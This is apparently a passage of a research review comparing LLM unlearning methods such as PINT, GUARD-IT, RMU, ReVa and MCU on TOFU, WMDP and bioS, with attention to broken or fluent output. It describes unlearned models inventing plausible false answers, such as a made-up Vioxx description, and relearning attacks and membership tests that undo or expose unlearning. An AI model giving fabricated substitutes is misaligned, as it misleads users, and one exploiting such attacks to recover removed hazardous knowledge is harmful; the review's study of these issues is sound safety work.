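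PINT can also break the text. With a small λ, the answers were fluent but often still contained the facts the model was meant to forget. With a moderate λ, many were fluent but false, and some were incoherent. One, about the themes of an author's books, began "au, su, reader, dis inquirin'" and continued in invented words. With a large λ, the model mostly gave empty answers.

This follows because HSIC measures statistical dependence, and on TOFU the loss covers every token of the answer, including "was" and "a" as well as "florist". Full independence would cut next-token accuracy on these answers to about 1%, the blind-guessing baseline. It would also rule out ordinary grammar, because grammar alone predicts many of the next words. In an illustration by Shkabrii and colleagues, a model that has lost only the occupations still predicts six of nine tokens correctly, so it must be far from independence.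 The fluent false answers therefore come from partial forgetting, and the text can fail without any pull toward a single point.

Shkabrii and colleagues compared PINT with RMU and five other methods on eight benchmarks, using about 2,400 settings in total. They scored each method by the area under its curve of usefulness against forgetting, where 1 means the method reached the target without losing any usefulness. PINT averaged 0.95, and no other method exceeded 0.90.

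They also built their own test, bioS. They taught Llama-3.2-1B the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 of them. Both PINT and RMU brought accuracy on those occupations close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the same people's majors fell from 99% to 19% with RMU, but only to 97% with PINT.

Collapse could explain this, because a model that has lost everything specific to a question about a person can't answer another question about that person. But the gap could also come from where the two losses apply. RMU's loss applies partway through the network, where the hidden states for a person's name are probably similar in both kinds of question, so the forget and retain losses conflict. PINT's loss applies to the final state from which the model predicts the answer, after the model has processed which attribute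 the question asks for. Tuning RMU over layers didn't eliminate the gap, which makes this second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The answers are also single words chosen from eight options, so bioS doesn't test whether either model can write sentences.

The two methods are most closely matched on WMDP, where both trained the same matrices as the released RMU code, in layers 5 to 7 of Zephyr-7B, and used the same texts. The main remaining differences are the forget loss and the layer where the losses apply. Written answers from these two models would be the most informative comparison available, but Shkabrii and colleagues scored the models on multiple-choice questions. The sample answers they print are from PINT, the original model and the retrained one.

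### Rotation without added length

GUARD-IT, the method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026), leaves the weights unchanged and alters hidden states while the model runs. It first sorts the forget texts into topics with a separate sentence encoder. It then stores the model's average hidden state at one layer for each topic, and a similar average for the retain texts.

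When a question arrives, a gate compares it with the stored topics. If no topic has a cosine of at least 0.55 with the question, the model runs as usual. Otherwise the program averages the vectors of the matching topics, removes the part that points along the retain average, and scales the rest to the length of a typical hidden state. Calling the result v, it replaces each hidden state h at that layer with

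h′ = (h − α·v) × ‖h‖ / ‖h − α·v‖

The fraction restores the vector's original length, so the operation changes only its direction. If h is as long as v, a strength of α = 0.2 turns h by at most about 11.5 degrees. The operation also doesn't collapse two different states of that length into one.

Turani and colleagues tested GUARD-IT mainly on TOFU. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B after removing 1% of TOFU's authors. The forgetting score is high when the model gives little probability to the true answers. The clean-text score is a trained classifier's average probability that an answer to a forget question is not gibberish. All scores run from 0 to 1.

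| Llama-3.2-3B | Utility | Forgetting | Clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all authors | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Trained without the forget authors | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| RMU | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| GRUN, NPO version | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| GUARD-IT | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

GUARD-IT forgot slightly more than retraining did, and its text was only a little worse. GRUN trains a gate and an edit to the hidden states to make the true answers less likely. It forgot a similar amount, but its output was almost entirely gibberish. GRUN's training loss doesn't pull states to an anchor, so this is another case in which the text broke down without one.

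The RMU row can't serve as a test of collapse because that model hardly forgot anything, probably because it had too little training. The forget set had 40 questions, so ten passes in batches of 32 gave at most about 20 updates. At a learning rate of 1e-5, a weight could move by at most about 0.0002 in total, less than a hundredth of the most it could move in Dang and colleagues' runs on Zephyr-7B.

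A variant of RMU with a different retain loss did better when Turani and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.2-1B ten times in a row, with new authors to forget each time. Its average of utility and forgetting reached 0.48. If utility was no higher than the original 0.60, this implies a forgetting score of at least 0.40. The clean-text score was 0.91. Steering like RMU's can therefore produce a fair amount of forgetting and still leave the text readable, presumably while the states are still well short of the anchor.

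For GUARD-IT, the effects of layer and strength (α) are clearest on the 1B model, which has 16 layers. Forgetting increased with α at every layer. At α = 0.1, rotating at layers 1 to 4 gave forgetting scores of roughly 0.46 to 0.76, while layers 9 to 14 gave only 0.07 to 0.29. These scores are calculated from the averages of forgetting and utility that Turani and colleagues report. The earliest layers also lost fluency first. At α = 0.2, layer 4 combined strong forgetting with a clean-text score of 0.83. From α = 0.3 up, the clean-text score fell to between 0.60 and 0.70 at every layer from 1 to 12.

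Of the candidate explanations, only unfamiliar input fits that decline, because the rotation causes neither collapse nor excessive length. The damage is fairly mild, though, as text with a clean-text score of 0.65 is far less broken than a page of line breaks.

Utility stayed at 0.60 for every layer and strength because the gate applied the rotation to only about 1% of unrelated inputs, such as questions about other authors and general facts. The rest ran through the original model. When Turani and colleagues removed the gate and merged all topics into one vector, the 1B model's utility fell to zero. The constant 0.60 therefore shows that the gate is selective, but doesn't measure how harmful the rotation is.

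The same experiment suggests that direction matters for fluency. With 5% of the authors in the forget set, the clean-text score on forget questions dropped from 0.81 to 0.13. The gate had already been triggering on 86% of those questions, so removing it can explain little of the drop. If nothing else in the set-up differed, most of the drop must come from using one merged vector. In another comparison, leaving in the part of v that forget and retain texts share didn't change forgetting much, but made the text deteriorate at a lower α.

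GUARD-IT's fluency can't be credited to the absence of collapse alone, because the method also differs from RMU in other ways. It involves no training, subtracts a meaningful direction, preserves length and modifies only selected questions. The facts in TOFU also came from recent fine-tuning and may be easier to disturb than knowledge from pretraining. However, GUARD-IT's effect isn't limited to TOFU's invented authors. On WMDP-Cyber, it lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5%, with less than a point lost on MMLU.

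### A fixed target that produces refusals

Gu and colleagues tested whether unlearned models are honest about what they no longer know. They call a model dishonest if it confidently reconstructs the forgotten knowledge, makes up a substitute, or admits ignorance but answers when asked again. They asked each model WMDP biology questions without answer options, counted explicit refusals and statements of uncertainty, and then repeated each refused question. They also gave the multiple-choice version with a fifth option, "I don't know", and measured how much the rate of choosing it varied with small changes in prompt format. The figures are percentages, except in the last column, which gives a standard deviation in percentage points.

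| Model | Refused once | Refused twice | Chose "I don't know" | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85 | 1.53 | 3.30 | 1.12 |
| RMU | 1.36 | 0.19 | 8.79 | 12.13 |
| RMU, then fine-tuned to say "I don't know" | 63.41 | 26.17 | 19.26 | 22.67 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86 | 45.42 | 7.18 | 2.24 |

RMU made the model no more likely to say it didn't know, and the model maintained only about one in seven of its few refusals when asked a second question. The fifth option gives another check on collapse, because a fully converged model would choose it on every question or on none for a given prompt format. This model chose it 8.79% of the time, which suggests that it hadn't fully converged on the test questions.

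Models trained with some of the other methods seemed much more likely to choose "I don't know". To check this, Gu and colleagues replaced that option with "I like the weather in California", and models trained by gradient ascent chose the new sentence about as often as they had chosen "I don't know". These models had learned to avoid the first four answer letters. They also put very high logits on a few tokens at the start of their answers, while the RMU model's top logits were smaller and less concentrated, like the original model's.

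Gu and colleagues say RMU typically fails by inventing answers, as in the Vioxx example. But their refusal rate can't show how often this happens, because invented and meaningless answers both count as non-refusals.

ReVa, their own method, is the most awkward case for the collapse explanation. It starts from a model that has already undergone RMU and trains it with a loss of the same form, but replaces the random direction u with a refusal direction r:

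L_forget = average over tokens t of ‖M_updated(t) − c·r‖²

The direction r was derived from 20 prompts that the RMU model had refused. This loss also reaches zero only when all forget-set tokens have the same hidden state, yet the resulting model refused about 61% of the questions. As with concept-vector anchors, the direction affects what the model writes.

A model with every position at c·r couldn't write "I don't know", because it would have the same logits after each word. So in ReVa, either the hidden states did not reach the target or the words of the refusal were not steered. ReVa worked best at layers 18 and 25. Ordinary hidden states there are much longer than at layer 7, and in Dang and colleagues' sweep they hardly responded to a short anchor. ReVa therefore shows that a model trained with a loss that rewards collapse can still write sentences, but not that it can do so once collapsed.

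The third row of the table supports the same conclusion. After RMU, two epochs of fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers made the model refuse most questions, while its WMDP accuracy stayed low. So readable replies can return without the knowledge. However, this kind of fine-tuning can also retrain the later layers, and the model maintained fewer than half of its refusals when Gu and colleagues asked again.

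### Leaving the dominant directions free

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, change which differences between hidden states the loss penalises. They find the directions in which the original model's states vary most on forget texts, using principal component analysis. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and the rest are minor components. Their variant, MCU, uses the loss

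L_forget = average over tokens t of ‖P(M_updated(t)) − c·u‖²

where P removes the dominant directions and the direction of the average state. The remaining part must still move to a fixed point, but tokens can keep differing along the directions that P removes. If loss of those differences is what breaks sentences, MCU should write better text than RMU at the same forgetting score.

Xiao and colleagues developed MCU for a different purpose, to make unlearning harder to reverse. They argue that further training easily reverses changes along dominant directions, so changes along other directions should last longer. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B. "After relearning" is the model's accuracy on a fifth of the forget questions after fine-tuning on the rest. WikiText loss is relative to the original model's.

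| Topic and method | WMDP | After relearning | MMLU | WikiText loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, original | 57.6 | – | 65.1 | 1.000 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 | 1.207 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 | 1.202 |
| Biology, original | 64.0 | – | 65.1 | 1.000 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 | 1.300 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.0 | 48.7 | 46.5 | 1.205 |

The forgetting scores match well enough for a useful comparison, but none of the measures covers text the model writes about the forgotten topics, so it is unknown whether its fluency on viruses or exploits changed. WikiText loss measures how well the model predicts ordinary encyclopedia articles, and it improved noticeably only in the biology run. Both methods also reduced MMLU accuracy far more here than RMU did in the original experiments, so a fluency test on these models would have to separate the breakdown on forget topics from general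 damage.

MCU alone barely slowed relearning. It helped more when combined with CIR, an existing technique that removes dominant directions from the gradient. After relearning, accuracy on the cyber questions was 50.5% with CIR alone and 43.3% with both. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) replaced RMU's squared distances with cosines, which removes the pressure to lengthen hidden states, but they measured only accuracy and toxicity.

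### Whether broken text is a fault

Broken text keeps dangerous knowledge from people who can only send prompts. Shkabrii and colleagues similarly note that PINT's empty answers reveal nothing about the forgotten facts. Fluent answers are riskier because they can still contain those facts. PINT still reveals facts at weaker settings, and when Turani and colleagues asked their 8B model about the florist and the game developer, it named both occupations correctly even with GUARD-IT applied.

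Broken text, such as a string of commas, is also hard to mistake for information, but a reader may believe an invented description of Vioxx. Gu and colleagues object to plausible substitutes for this reason and consider them more misleading than an admission of ignorance.

They don't accept arbitrary output either, because it doesn't show the user that the model lacks the knowledge. A nursing student who asks about an influenza drug and receives blank lines can't tell whether the software failed, the question was badly worded or the developer removed the topic. RMU models also lose accuracy on neighbouring school subjects, so some users who get broken text may have asked harmless questions.

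If a model's text breaks down on certain topics, that also reveals which topics its developer removed. Turani and colleagues measured a subtler form of this leak with five tests designed to distinguish forget examples from unseen ones. A score of 0.5 is chance, and before unlearning the tests scored about 1.0. With GUARD-IT, four of the five scores fell to about 0.25, because the model now assigned lower probability to the forget examples than to text it had never seen. An attacker who knows this can reverse the decision rule and score about 0.75. The GUARD-IT model still wrote fluently, and a model that produces gibberish would presumably be easier to detect.

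How much the leak matters depends on what the developer removed. The topics in WMDP are public, so little is lost if a user discovers that a model has unlearned virology. With personal data, the fact that a model avoids a particular name may itself be sensitive. An explicit refusal reveals the topic just as clearly. A plausible false answer, like those a retrained model gives, hides the removal better, but it is dishonest by Gu and colleagues' definition. Shkabrii and colleagues use the retrained model as their reference and deliberately don't specify how the model should reply, noting earlier evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary data can undo learned refusals.

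Turani and colleagues also tried keeping their gate and adding an instruction to refuse whenever the gate triggered. The 3B model's text stayed clean, with a score of 0.92. Its forgetting score was only 0.11, because the instruction left the true answers nearly as probable as before.
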